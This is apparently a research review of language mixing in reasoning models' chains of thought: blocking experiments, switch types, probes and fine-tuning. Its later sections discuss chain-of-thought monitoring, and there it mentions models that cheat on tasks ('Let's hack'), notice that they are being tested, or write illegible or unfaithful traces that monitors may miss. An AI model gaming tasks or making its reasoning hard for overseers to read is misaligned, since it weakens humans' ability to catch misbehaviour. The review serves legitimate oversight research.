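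The other explanation is that the model is better at maths in English, and mixing helps only because it lets the model do some of its reasoning in English. With English prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview hardly ever mixed languages and scored 92.6% on MATH500. So it did best with almost no mixing, slightly worse when it mixed, and worst in Chinese alone. Of the 30 harder problems in AIME 2024, it solved 16 in English and 11 in Chinese. The Gaokao Cloze results also fit this explanation, since it is the only one of the three sets where the model did better with Chinese prompts, and the only one where Li and colleagues report that preventing it from using English helped.

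The small amount of English is a puzzle for this account. Only 4.3% of the tokens in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to the Chinese MATH500 problems were in English, yet allowing English recovered 5.6 of the 7.6 points between the Chinese-only score and the score with English prompts. Either a few English words improve accuracy a lot, perhaps by naming a theorem or starting a check, or part of the 5.6 points reflects harm that blocking English did to the Chinese-only score.

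A useful test would be to have a model solve Chinese problems while reasoning only in English. If English is what helps, the model should be at least as accurate as when it mixes the two languages.

### The same method on logic puzzles

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), a different group from the makers of Tina, ran that comparison on other models in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. They gave knights-and-knaves puzzles to three models distilled from R1, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the model has to work out who is which from what two to eight characters say. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave". The answer is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

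Wang and colleagues translated the puzzles from English into five other languages. They then blocked whole scripts during the reasoning and left the final answer unrestricted. Latin script stands in for English here, although it would also allow French, and Han means Chinese characters. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was:

| Prompt language | No restriction | Own script only | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
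|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |

With Chinese prompts, holding the models to Chinese lowered accuracy by only one point on average, and the 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the restriction. This is some evidence that blocking a script doesn't always do harm. It is not a strong test, because these models rarely mixed languages anyway, so blocking should have had little effect. On the Chinese MATH500 problems, Li and colleagues found that only 0.24% of the 32-billion-parameter model's tokens were in another language, about an eighteenth of QwQ-32B-Preview's share.

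Forcing the models to reason in Latin script about Chinese puzzles lowered their accuracy from 66% to 56%, even though they scored 83% on the puzzles in English. This makes it harder to argue that English is what matters, and it means that a high score on English prompts is a poor guide to how English reasoning affects accuracy on Chinese ones. The drop may be partly due to the characters' names. Wang and colleagues had translated those too, so a trace in Latin script couldn't repeat them as they appeared in the puzzle.

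Arabic, Hindi and Japanese prompts show the opposite pattern. Accuracy on all three rose a lot when the models had to reason in Latin script, and Hindi accuracy fell to 5% when they had to use Hindi's own script. Han script helped with Arabic and a little with Hindi, but not with Japanese. These large effects come from moving the whole trace into a stronger language. When the models could use both Latin and Han, accuracy was never more than a point higher than with the better of the two alone.

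The 32-billion-parameter model was an exception on Arabic prompts. It scored 81% when limited to Arabic and Han, against 37% with Arabic alone and 45% with Han alone. With no restriction it scored only 35%, although it was free to use the same combination. The apparent benefit from mixing may be a quirk of this model, since the other two showed nothing similar. In any case, a model that mixed languages strategically should have used the combination without being restricted to it.

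According to Wang and colleagues, *Logic-RL* (Tian Xie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of logic puzzles, found that responses without mixing were more accurate. Li and colleagues object that the study used a smaller model and a single puzzle dataset. The objection is fair, but their own blocking experiments used one model and only maths. The bigger weakness is that the study compared mixed with unmixed responses without changing whether the model mixed languages, so harder puzzles may have led to both more mixing and more mistakes.

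### Teaching a model to mix

Researchers can also mix languages deliberately. Son, Yang and colleagues did this with Korean and English in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025, ICLR 2026). They had Qwen3-32B write traces mostly in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They then discarded any trace in which Korean characters made up less than 5% or more than 20% of the text. They wanted to keep the model's stronger reasoning in English while avoiding the mistranslations that occur when it works on a Korean question in English alone.

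They fine-tuned two smaller models on these traces, and on all-English and all-Korean ones for comparison:

| Model | Trace language | Korean language and culture | Maths | Korean exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | English | 50.3 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Korean | 40.6 | 25.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mixed | 54.9 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | English | 66.2 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Korean | 67.2 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
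| Kanana-1.5-8B | Mixed | 74.6 | 57.4 | 64.4 |

Mixed traces were more accurate in five of the six comparisons. The exception is maths with Kanana, where English-only traces scored 3.1 points higher. In maths, English and mixed traces differ much less from each other than from Korean traces, which score at least 22.5 points lower than either for both models. Mixing improves on English most clearly in Korean language and culture, where the exact Korean wording matters most. On the Korean exams, mixed traces scored less than a point higher than English ones.

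Son and colleagues' three sets of traces may have differed in more than language, since one set could contain clearer or more detailed solutions than another. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) removed most of that problem in *Isolating the Language Shell*. They had a language model rewrite about 7,200 correct English solutions to primary-school maths problems in two ways, keeping the steps, equations and answers the same. One version was a full translation into Korean, Chinese or German, and the other stayed in English except for names and key terms, which were in the target language. They fine-tuned two models of about 4 billion parameters on each version and tested them on new problems at two levels of difficulty.

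Accuracy after training on mixed traces did not clearly differ from accuracy after training on English ones in any of the 12 combinations of model, language and difficulty. With Qwen3-4B, both kinds of trace led to higher accuracy than full translations in some of the tests. On the harder Chinese problems, that model scored 44.4% after training on either English or mixed traces and 35.2% after training on Chinese ones. Gemma-3-4B showed no clear differences, but it got so few of the harder problems right that there was little room for any to appear.

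The models' own output strengthens the case for English. On the harder problems, the versions of Qwen3-4B trained on mixed traces wrote about 99% of their reasoning in English. Training on mixed text had mostly taught them to reason in English, and they still kept their advantage over the translated version. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes a similar experience adapting a tool-using model to Korean. English reasoning beat Korean reasoning even on Korean prompts, and adding traces translated into Korean helped little, so the developers trained the model to reason in English and answer in Korean.

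The mixed traces in these experiments are English with some Korean, Chinese or German terms, whereas QwQ-32B-Preview writes Chinese with some English in it. The results may therefore not apply to QwQ-32B-Preview.

### Why the results differ

The effect of holding a model to one language should depend on how much it would otherwise use the other language and how much better that language is for the task. This largely reconciles the findings. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in most of its answers to the Chinese MATH500 problems, which were translated from English, so blocking English removed something useful. On the Chinese exam questions, mixing moved it away from its stronger language. The R1-distilled models probably mixed too little on Chinese puzzles for a restriction to matter much, whereas on Hindi puzzles almost any other language worked better than Hindi.

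Accuracy probably also depends on whether the model is held to one language during training or afterwards. A reward during training lets the model find other ways to express the same step, which may be why DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model kept its maths scores. A finished model can't adapt when words are blocked, so the 5.6-point drop may overstate what QwQ-32B-Preview would lose if it had learned to reason only in Chinese.

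Two more runs of QwQ-32B-Preview on the Chinese MATH500 problems would largely settle whether mixing itself improves accuracy. One would force the model to reason only in English, and the other would block Chinese words as often as Li and colleagues blocked English ones. The case for mixing would be much stronger if English-only reasoning scored below 90.6% and blocking Chinese words barely lowered accuracy.

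## When models switch language and which switches help

Blocking English throughout an answer measures only the overall effect of mixing, so helpful and harmful switches may cancel out. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at individual switches.

### Four kinds of switch

Li and colleagues describe four main kinds of switch in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces. The most common is to a word or short phrase that is more precise or shorter in the other language, such as "undefined" in the polar-coordinates trace. The Chinese alternatives are slightly ambiguous, since "无意义" can also mean "meaningless" and "未定义" can suggest that something hasn't been defined yet. Each also takes two tokens, while "undefined" takes one. But a one-token difference is tiny in a trace of about 2,000 tokens, and Chinese maths textbooks routinely use "无意义" to mean "undefined".

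The second kind is a switch to an English technical term, as in "我记得有 polynomial long division 这种方法" (I remember there's a method called polynomial long division). Li and colleagues suspect that the model has limited room to store specialist terms in several languages. If so, blocking English should do the most harm at these switches, because the model would have to use a Chinese term it has learned less well.

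Other switches are stock phrases. One trace ends "所以，最终答案是13535。Final Answer" (so, the final answer is 13535, followed by the English heading). The Chinese has already stated the answer, so the heading can't have helped the model find it. But the same group includes "wait a minute, 我需要确认一下这个结论" (wait a minute, I need to double-check this conclusion). That English phrase could be useful if it leads to a check more reliably than its Chinese equivalent.

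Finally, the model sometimes changes language completely when it is stuck. In one trace it writes "可能题目有误，或者我哪里理解错了。或者，perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4" (maybe there's an error in the question, or I misunderstood something; or, perhaps...) and carries on in English. Li and colleagues suggest that this may help it "clear its mind" or find cues in the other language. The model usually does this on harder problems and often still gets them wrong. That doesn't prove the change was useless, since those attempts were already going badly.

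Li and colleagues don't report how common each kind is, so it is unclear how much of the mixing could affect an answer. The one switch into Chinese that they show in full probably didn't. The problem, written in English, is to convert 56 Drinkets to Trinkets, two invented currencies. The model works out in English that the answer is 6 Trinkets, writes "一致的结果是6 Trinkets" (the consistent result is 6 Trinkets), then finishes in English.

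### When models mix more

Wang and colleagues found more mixing on harder problems and in science subjects. Distilled models also mixed more than the base models they came from. Li and colleagues found a similar link with difficulty on the Chinese MATH500 problems. Harder problems led to longer traces, and longer traces had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of English.

Li and colleagues interpret this as a strategy for difficult problems. But a model also has more chances to get stuck in a long trace, and if it then switched entirely to English, the English share would rise whether or not the switch helped. English already in the trace also makes further English more likely.

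Wang and colleagues also compared the scripts in the traces with those in the models' internal representations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer before a token comes out. The scripts matched closely, and the researchers conclude that mixing reflects a preference in the model's internal processing. This makes it less likely that switches are errors in the final step of producing a token. It doesn't show that switches are useful, because an internal preference for English could sometimes lead to mistakes.

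In Wang and colleagues' tests, final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt even when the reasoning didn't. Later work shows this depends on the model. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave five reasoning models maths problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty. They told the models to reason and answer in the language of the problem, then used software to detect the language of each trace and each answer. Their scores therefore measure whether a trace is in the requested language, not how many times it switches.

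The largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, never reasoned in Arabic on the Arabic problems at any difficulty level. Shafique and Marchisio attribute this to a preference for English. Yet in all eight languages, at least 90% of its answers were in the requested language, even on the hardest problems. The four smaller models fell below 90% in six or seven of the languages on those problems. One of them, OLMo-3-7B-Think, answered 77.6% of the easiest Chinese problems in Chinese, but only 13.9% of those at the next difficulty level.

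Accuracy sometimes rose when a model changed language. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model reasoned in Swahili on 89.9% of the easiest Swahili problems and on 1.9% at the next level. Its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%, although the problems were supposed to be harder. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that it solved more of them by switching to a language it handles better. The large gains from Latin script on the Hindi puzzles fit that explanation, but the two levels of Swahili problems also differ in content. A school word problem may require a better understanding of Swahili than a university equation does.

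The stronger language isn't always English. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, by Eleanor Lin and David Jurgens, began with about 7,000 traces from 15 models and 18 prompt languages. Most prompts that led to mixing produced traces mainly in English, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often produced traces mainly in Chinese. Many of the switches translated part of the question into a language with more training data, or quoted the question in its original wording. Li and colleagues' four kinds of switch don't include quotation, though a model reasoning in one language about a question in another would need it.

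### Predicting whether a switch will help

Li and colleagues tried to separate useful switches from harmful ones with a probe, a small network trained to make predictions from a larger model's internal activations. Their probe predicts whether a switch at a given point would help QwQ-32B-Preview reach the right answer, not whether the model is about to switch.

They first collected candidate points. Some were natural switches, which the model had made by itself. Others were places where it hadn't switched but was undecided between the two languages. To find these, they calculated language entropy from the total probability of an English next token, p_en, and of a Chinese one, p_ch. They rescaled the two so that they added up to 1, giving p′_en and p′_ch, and then computed

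H = −p′_en log₂(p′_en) − p′_ch log₂(p′_ch)

H_final = (p_en + p_ch) × H

Suppose p_en is 0.3 and p_ch is 0.5, with the other 0.2 going to digits and symbols. The rescaled probabilities are 0.375 and 0.625, so H is about 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. Multiplying H by 0.8, the sum of p_en and p_ch, gives an H_final of about 0.76, which makes this a good place to try a switch. In the middle of a formula, p_en and p_ch might be only 0.03 and 0.05. H would still be about 0.95, but H_final would be about 0.08, because the next token is unlikely to be a word in either language.

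At each candidate point, Li and colleagues compared two complete answers, one with the switch and one without. They blocked the switch if the model had made it naturally, and otherwise forced one by allowing only tokens of the other language. They called a switch beneficial if only the version with it was correct, harmful if only the version without it was correct, and neutral if it made no difference to the result.

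The probe's main input is the model's activations at the candidate point, taken from five layers between the bottom and the top of the network and compressed into a shorter list of numbers. Li and colleagues also gave it the language entropy, the direction of the switch, and whether the switch was natural. The probe has two output heads, which are small networks, one for natural switches and one for switches that the software might add. Each head estimates the probabilities that a switch is beneficial, neutral or harmful.

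Most candidates were neutral, so training gave them a tenth of the weight of the others. Training also treated a switch as more likely to be beneficial if the answer without it was much longer. The probe therefore partly learned to favour shorter answers, which aren't necessarily more accurate.

Once trained, the probe runs while the model writes. If the model is about to switch and the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold, the software blocks the switch. If the model isn't about to switch but its language entropy is high, the software forces a switch when the estimated probability of benefit is above another threshold. Li and colleagues chose both thresholds using problems kept out of the probe's training.

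### Most switches made no difference

Combining the candidates that Li and colleagues used for training, validation and testing gives these totals:

| Problems | Labelled switches | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 11,986 | 10.5% | 80.3% | 9.2% |
| Gaokao Cloze | 2,670 | 14.3% | 75.7% | 10.0% |

On MATH500, beneficial switches barely outnumber harmful ones. The counts include forced switches, so they don't measure how helpful the model's unforced switches are. Still, they make it hard to argue that a typical switch helps.

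Even the beneficial labels may have little to do with language. Changing one word can change the rest of a trace, and if the answer changes as a result, the switch is counted as helpful or harmful. Replacing Chinese words with Chinese synonyms would show how often this happens, but the blocking experiment also lacked this control.

This kind of disruption would also bias the labels, because QwQ-32B-Preview gets about nine in ten of the Chinese MATH500 problems right without any intervention. If blocking a natural switch in a correct trace leaves the answer right, the switch is labeled neutral, and if it makes the answer wrong, the switch is labeled beneficial, so the switch can never be labeled harmful. Forcing a switch into a correct trace has the opposite bias, since the added switch can be labeled neutral or harmful but never beneficial. Random disruption alone could therefore make the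 model's own switches look well chosen and added ones look bad. Separate counts for natural and forced switches, together with the synonym test, would help settle whether this happens.

### Small gains from guided switching

Li and colleagues tested the probe on problems that they had kept out of its training. They scored its decisions with a measure they call utility. Blocking a harmful switch or adding a beneficial one earns +1, while blocking a beneficial switch or adding a harmful one costs 1. Everything else scores 0, and utility is the average over all candidates. They then let the probe guide the model's writing and compared its accuracy with that of the model alone:

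| Probe trained on | Tested on | Utility | Accuracy gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | MATH500 | 0.0056 | 1.62 ± 1.01 |
| Gaokao Cloze | Gaokao Cloze | 0.00014 | 2.92 ± 2.12 |
| MATH500 | Gaokao Cloze | −0.0004 | 2.12 |
| Gaokao Cloze | MATH500 | 0.0024 | 3.00 |
| MATH500 | AIME 2024 | 0.0036 | 0.00 |
| Gaokao Cloze | AIME 2024 | 0.0054 | 3.33 |
| Both | AIME 2024 | 0.0033 | 3.00 |

(The first two rows are averages over five random splits of the problems, with standard deviations.)

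None of the changes is negative, which is mildly encouraging, but the tests were small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.33 points. (The 3.00 in the last row doesn't match any whole number of problems out of 30.) Li and colleagues held out a fifth of the 118 Gaokao Cloze problems for each test, or about 24, so one problem is worth about 4.2 points. The average gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra problem per test.

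The gain of "up to 6.25 percentage points" in the paper's abstract comes from the best of the five Gaokao splits. The figure is puzzling because it equals one problem in 16 or two in 32, which doesn't fit a test of 24 problems. Perhaps the calculation included only problems where the model mixed languages, in which case the gain could come from a single problem.

Accuracy also rose by more than the utility scores predict. Li and colleagues estimate that each Chinese problem gives the model about eight chances to switch, so the expected gain is roughly eight times the utility. For Gaokao Cloze, the expected gain is 8 × 0.00014, or about 0.1 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 2.92 points. Judged by utility, the probe trained on MATH500 made slightly more bad decisions than good ones on Gaokao Cloze, yet accuracy still rose by 2.12 points. Either the utility score misses most of what the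 probe does, or much of the gain is luck, which is the simpler explanation with so few problems.

MATH500 is the best case for the probe because it has more test problems and both utility and accuracy improved. But with Chinese prompts, the gain would raise the model's accuracy from 90.6% to about 92.2%, still slightly below its 92.6% with English prompts.

A simpler rule might work as well as the probe. QwQ-32B-Preview did better on Gaokao Cloze when it used only Chinese, so the probe could have improved its score there by blocking English alone. Li and colleagues reply that almost two-thirds of the probe's interventions on that set promoted English, so it wasn't only keeping the model in Chinese. However, they didn't compare the probe with random interventions made equally often.

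Li and colleagues' examples don't settle the matter either. In one, the model mixes up the labels of a triangle's sides, writes in English, "Wait, no, in standard notation", and lists the correct labels. When it returns to Chinese, the probe changes "表达式" (expression) to "notation", which Li and colleagues think makes a clearer link to the earlier sentence. The model goes on to get the right answer, but it had corrected the labels before the probe changed the word. In another example, the probe changes the Chinese word for "elegant" to the English one. Li and colleagues suggest that calling one's own solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese, but it is unclear why avoiding this would help a model solve an equation.

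Even a large gain from the probe would weaken the claim that the model switches only where it helps, because the probe could add little if the model already chose well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that QwQ-32B-Preview's own mixing is "suboptimal". At best, the probe shows that mixing could become strategic with outside help.

### Accurate switching and frequent switching

After their first collection, Lin and Jurgens looked for useful switching in a much larger set of 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. The prompts for this set were in Amharic, Hindi, Igbo, Indonesian, Malay, Swahili and Yoruba, so none were in Chinese.

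For each response, Lin and Jurgens measured how evenly the model divided the text between languages and how densely it switched, meaning the share of neighbouring token pairs that were in different languages. A 1,000-token trace that is half Swahili and half English, with a single switch in the middle, is perfectly even but has almost no density. Another language model rated how accurately the switched words kept the right sense and how fluent the switches sounded.

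In the second collection, the log-odds coefficients for a correct answer were 0.18 for accurate switching, 0.18 for an even mix of languages and −0.10 for dense switching. The coefficient for reasoning mainly in English instead of the prompt's language was larger, at 0.43, which means the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high. In the first collection, accurate switching was also associated with correct answers, but density had no clear effect.

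Fluent switching was associated with wrong answers in both collections. *Let's Think 一步一步* (the Chinese means "step by step"), an earlier abstract on a similar classification of switches, suggests that more natural, humanlike switching may improve performance, particularly in languages with little training data. The later results don't support this if fluency is a fair measure of naturalness. Fluency and accuracy of meaning can differ, as in traces from Burmese prompts, where switches read smoothly but often used words with the wrong meaning.

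QwQ-32B-Preview's mixing doesn't clearly match either the good or the bad pattern. It rarely switched languages on the Chinese MATH500 problems, but it used so little English that the mix was very uneven.

These correlations make it unlikely that more switching is better in general, but they can't show that accurate switching causes correct answers. Lin and Jurgens adjusted for differences between models, languages and questions, so strong models and easy questions don't fully explain the pattern. But a model that happens to interpret a question correctly on one attempt will probably both choose the right words in each language and get the right answer. Reasoning that has already gone wrong may also cause a model to switch back and forth.

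Their fine-tuning experiments come closer to testing causation. In one, they trained models on mixed-language traces from a stronger model, which might have placed its switches well. In another, they trained models on English traces with randomly chosen steps translated. If models can learn good switching from examples, the first should have improved their switching more. Neither changed it much, and training on traces in English or in the prompt's language didn't either.

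Training on ordinary translation, with no reasoning in the examples, helped more. It made switches more accurate and less dense, and it raised accuracy in the four languages with the least training data by an average of 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 3.11). Lin and Jurgens used a statistical analysis to attribute part of the improvement to better switching. But translation training could also help a model understand the question, which would improve both its switches and its answers.

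## How readable mixed-language reasoning is

Even if mixing languages helps a model, it can make the model's reasoning harder to check. People read traces to find mistakes, and developers use them to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes automated monitors that read a trace and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one or investigate. When a model cheats on a task, its trace often makes this explicit, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Traces have also helped researchers notice when a model has memorised a test or detected that it was being tested.

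The design of most leading language models gives a reason to expect the trace to contain important reasoning. Nearly all of them are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Information in the later layers can return to the earlier ones only through the text that the model writes, so the model has to use the trace as scratch paper for any long enough chain of dependent steps. Korbak and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee anyone can understand the text. They think people usually can because models learn from human language in pretraining, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could make the text less readable.

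### Who can read a mixed trace

Chinese–English mixing makes reasoning traces harder to read mainly for people who read only one of the two languages. In "因为除法会undefined" ("because the division would be undefined"), someone who reads only English can't tell what is undefined, and someone who reads only Chinese can't tell what is wrong with the division. These readers can miss a lot even when a trace contains little of the other language. For example, the small amount of English in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese traces included technical terms and changes of approach.

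A bilingual reader can follow a mixed-language trace directly, and others can translate it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, provide some evidence that translation preserves the important content. They had a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reason in Chinese about primary-school maths problems, then translated the traces into English with Google Translate. When the same model answered the English versions of the problems using these traces, it scored 87% with the Chinese originals and 86% with the translations. This was an easy test, since a finished trace often states the answer, and the traces were mostly in one language.

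Language models can usually read both Chinese and English, but it is less clear how well they judge text that switches between languages. For *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe the switching in traces from many languages. Human checkers found 85% of a sample of its descriptions plausible. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, rated the fluency of mixed-language text, but its ratings correlated at only 0.45 with the reference scores in a dataset that people had evaluated. Neither check involved looking for misbehaviour.

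### Tests of legibility

There seems to be no published test of how often monitors catch misbehaviour in mixed Chinese–English traces. The closest thing is a legibility score developed at Google DeepMind and described in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro rated traces from 0 to 4 by how easily the person who asked the question could follow them. A clear trace in the language of the question gets 4, a mixture of languages gets 2, and a trace entirely in another language gets 0. A separate coverage score measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. In one example, a model answers an English question about a right-angled triangle with a complete derivation in German, which gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

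Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. They acknowledge that the rule may not suit models that reason mainly in a language other than the user's. It would also penalise most of QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese traces, even for a user who reads English well.

Emmons and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces an average legibility score of 99.2%, although the model occasionally switched to Chinese. No trace from any model scored below 50% (2 out of 4), so with that average, at most 1.6% of R1's traces could have scored 50%. But the benchmarks were in English, and R1 mixes languages mainly on Chinese problems. The researchers also scored only traces that led to correct answers, which leaves out many of the traces where a model gets stuck and may change language completely.

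Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could use a stronger model's trace. This matters because developers may have to rely on weaker models to monitor stronger ones. They gave two small models progressively longer opening portions of traces from 12 reasoning models and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. Ranked by the small models' average accuracy across all portions, R1's traces came third and QwQ-32B's fourth, while those of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, came eleventh. Models known for mixing languages can therefore write traces that weaker models follow fairly well, but these problems were also in English, so the traces probably contained little mixing.

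### Text that nobody can follow

Some traces would be unreadable even after translation. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces an example that the evaluation organisation METR found when testing OpenAI's GPT-5. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by "Now final code steps". Every word is English, but an English speaker can't make sense of it.

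According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) found passages like this in otherwise valid traces from leading models. Removing the passages made the models perform considerably worse, which suggests that the models were using text that people couldn't understand. Instead, cutting any text may disrupt the reasoning, whatever the text means, much as blocking English might.

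### What language drift means

Sullivan and Koller set out to explain how training could produce such text. They define language drift as the distance between what a model writes and what people would write. For a prompt x, let P(z, y | x) be the probability that a person would write the trace z followed by the answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the model's probability of doing so. Then

drift = average over prompts of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln[P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

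where the sum covers every possible trace and answer. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Nobody can calculate P in practice, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown.

Under this definition, a model drifts when it becomes less likely to write what people would write. Suppose training makes a model mix languages in half of its traces and leaves the other half as before. Each ordinary trace becomes half as likely, so drift rises by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If mixed traces replaced 99% of the ordinary ones, the rise could be as large as ln 100, or about 4.6. But Sullivan and Koller say in a footnote that it is unclear how far mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people also switch languages. If P includes such switching, mixing may not add to drift.

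### Why RLVR allows unlimited drift

The first of Sullivan and Koller's three theorems is that RLVR puts no limit on drift. They model an RLVR run as any series of checkpoints in which the average reward never falls. A model that always writes the trace a person would be least likely to write, then gives the right answer, would earn the highest possible reward, because the reward depends only on the answer. Blending the starting model with growing proportions of this second model never lowers the average reward, so every blend counts as a possible result of RLVR. As the second model's share grows, ordinary traces become vanishingly rare and drift increases without limit.

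The theorem shows that the reward alone won't stop drift, but it doesn't show that real training produces much of it. The proof leaves out the terms in GRPO that keep each update small. Sullivan and Koller also cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

SFT limits how far a model can drift from human language, because it trains the model towards fixed examples. Sullivan and Koller model an SFT run as a series of checkpoints in which the fit to those examples never gets worse. The model therefore can't end up further from the examples than it started, and the examples are a fixed distance from human language, so the model's own distance from human language has a finite limit. That limit could still be large, and a particular SFT run could drift more than an RLVR run on the same task.

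### Does limiting drift lower accuracy?

The remaining theorem is that, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. A model gets the highest possible reward only if it always answers correctly. People sometimes answer incorrectly, so such a model has infinite drift by this definition. Any model within the limit can get more reward by moving slightly closer to that perfect model, but the best model within the limit would exceed it by doing so.

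Sullivan and Koller suggest that this may explain why rewarding language consistency lowered DeepSeek's scores. But their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the trace, so drift can increase even if the trace doesn't change. If people who write a certain set of traces then give the right answer 95% of the time, a model that writes the same traces but answers correctly 99.9% of the time has a drift of about 0.15. At 99.99%, its drift is about 0.26, and it keeps growing as the error rate approaches zero.

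The perfect model in this proof can write any trace, including one entirely in ordinary Chinese, and still get every answer right. The theorem therefore can't show that accuracy requires mixing languages.

Sullivan and Koller argue that a change in the answers alone still counts as language drift. If people can't solve a problem, they tend to write traces that lead to wrong answers. In their view, a model that writes the same traces and then gives the right answers must be using the words with different meanings. This might apply to problems at the edge of human knowledge. But people can solve MATH500 problems and write the solutions in one language, so a model can earn the reward by writing similar solutions. The theorem also doesn't show how much a particular limit would reduce accuracy, and Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested it experimentally.

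### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

They did test whether RLVR makes traces harder to follow than SFT does. They trained each of three small pretrained models five times with each method on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. They then cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through. Three other small models received only the partial trace, without the question, and had to predict the original model's answer. A prediction counted as correct if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong.

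| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | Same, at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

(The legibility figures combine the differences at all the cut points. Negative numbers mean that RLVR traces were harder to follow. Accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right.)

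Before training, Qwen often solved the problem but then kept inventing new questions, and only its last answer counted. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after solving the problem. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift happens when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. Three models are too few to establish this, but the comparison at similar accuracy makes it unlikely that the RLVR traces were harder to follow just because those models were worse at maths.

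The drift was also mild. In one problem, a groomer takes 30% off the $100 price of grooming a dog. The Llama model trained with RLVR writes "The total cost of the dog is $100" before working out the correct answer, $70. The wording is clumsy but easy to follow. Part of the legibility gap may come from a difference in style, because SFT trained the models to imitate clear, human-written solutions.

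In another test, models trained by the same method in separate runs tried to predict each other's answers from their reasoning traces. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR models did worse at this than the SFT models, by 0.17 and 0.09 respectively, apparently because each run had developed its own habits. If so, even a monitor trained on the same problems might struggle to read the traces. Chinese–English mixing is different because many people and models can already read both languages. The sample traces that Sullivan and Koller published are all in English, so this experiment has little direct bearing on mixing.

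### Readable but not faithful

A trace can be readable without showing how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Zhao and colleagues studied how much models depend on their traces by giving the model a problem in one language with a trace written for the same problem in another.

The traces strongly affected the model's scores. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 87% on Chinese problems with its own Chinese traces, but 40% with traces it had written in Telugu. On Telugu problems, Chinese traces raised its score from 38% to 87%. The language of the question also had an effect. With the same Swahili traces, the model scored 33% on English problems and 26% on Swahili ones.

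In a separate test of faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of each trace and recorded how often the model gave the planted number as its answer:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 56% | 71% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 26% | 54% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 12% | 59% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 70B | 24% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2% |

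The three distilled Qwen models followed the planted error more often in Chinese than in English, while the Llama model followed it more often in English. A low rate of following the error doesn't prove that the trace is unfaithful, since the model may have worked out the right answer from the earlier steps. It may also have memorised the problem, as Zhao and colleagues suspect the Qwen3 models did. A reader can't tell from the text alone how much the model relied on the trace. Each trace was also meant to be in one language, so it remains unknown whether switching languages partway through makes a trace less faithful.

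### What developers can do about mixing

Developers can leave the mixing alone and translate traces for readers who need a translation. This avoids interfering with the model's reasoning, and an automated monitor can still read the original. But a monitor that flagged every change of language would raise constant false alarms with a model like QwQ-32B-Preview.

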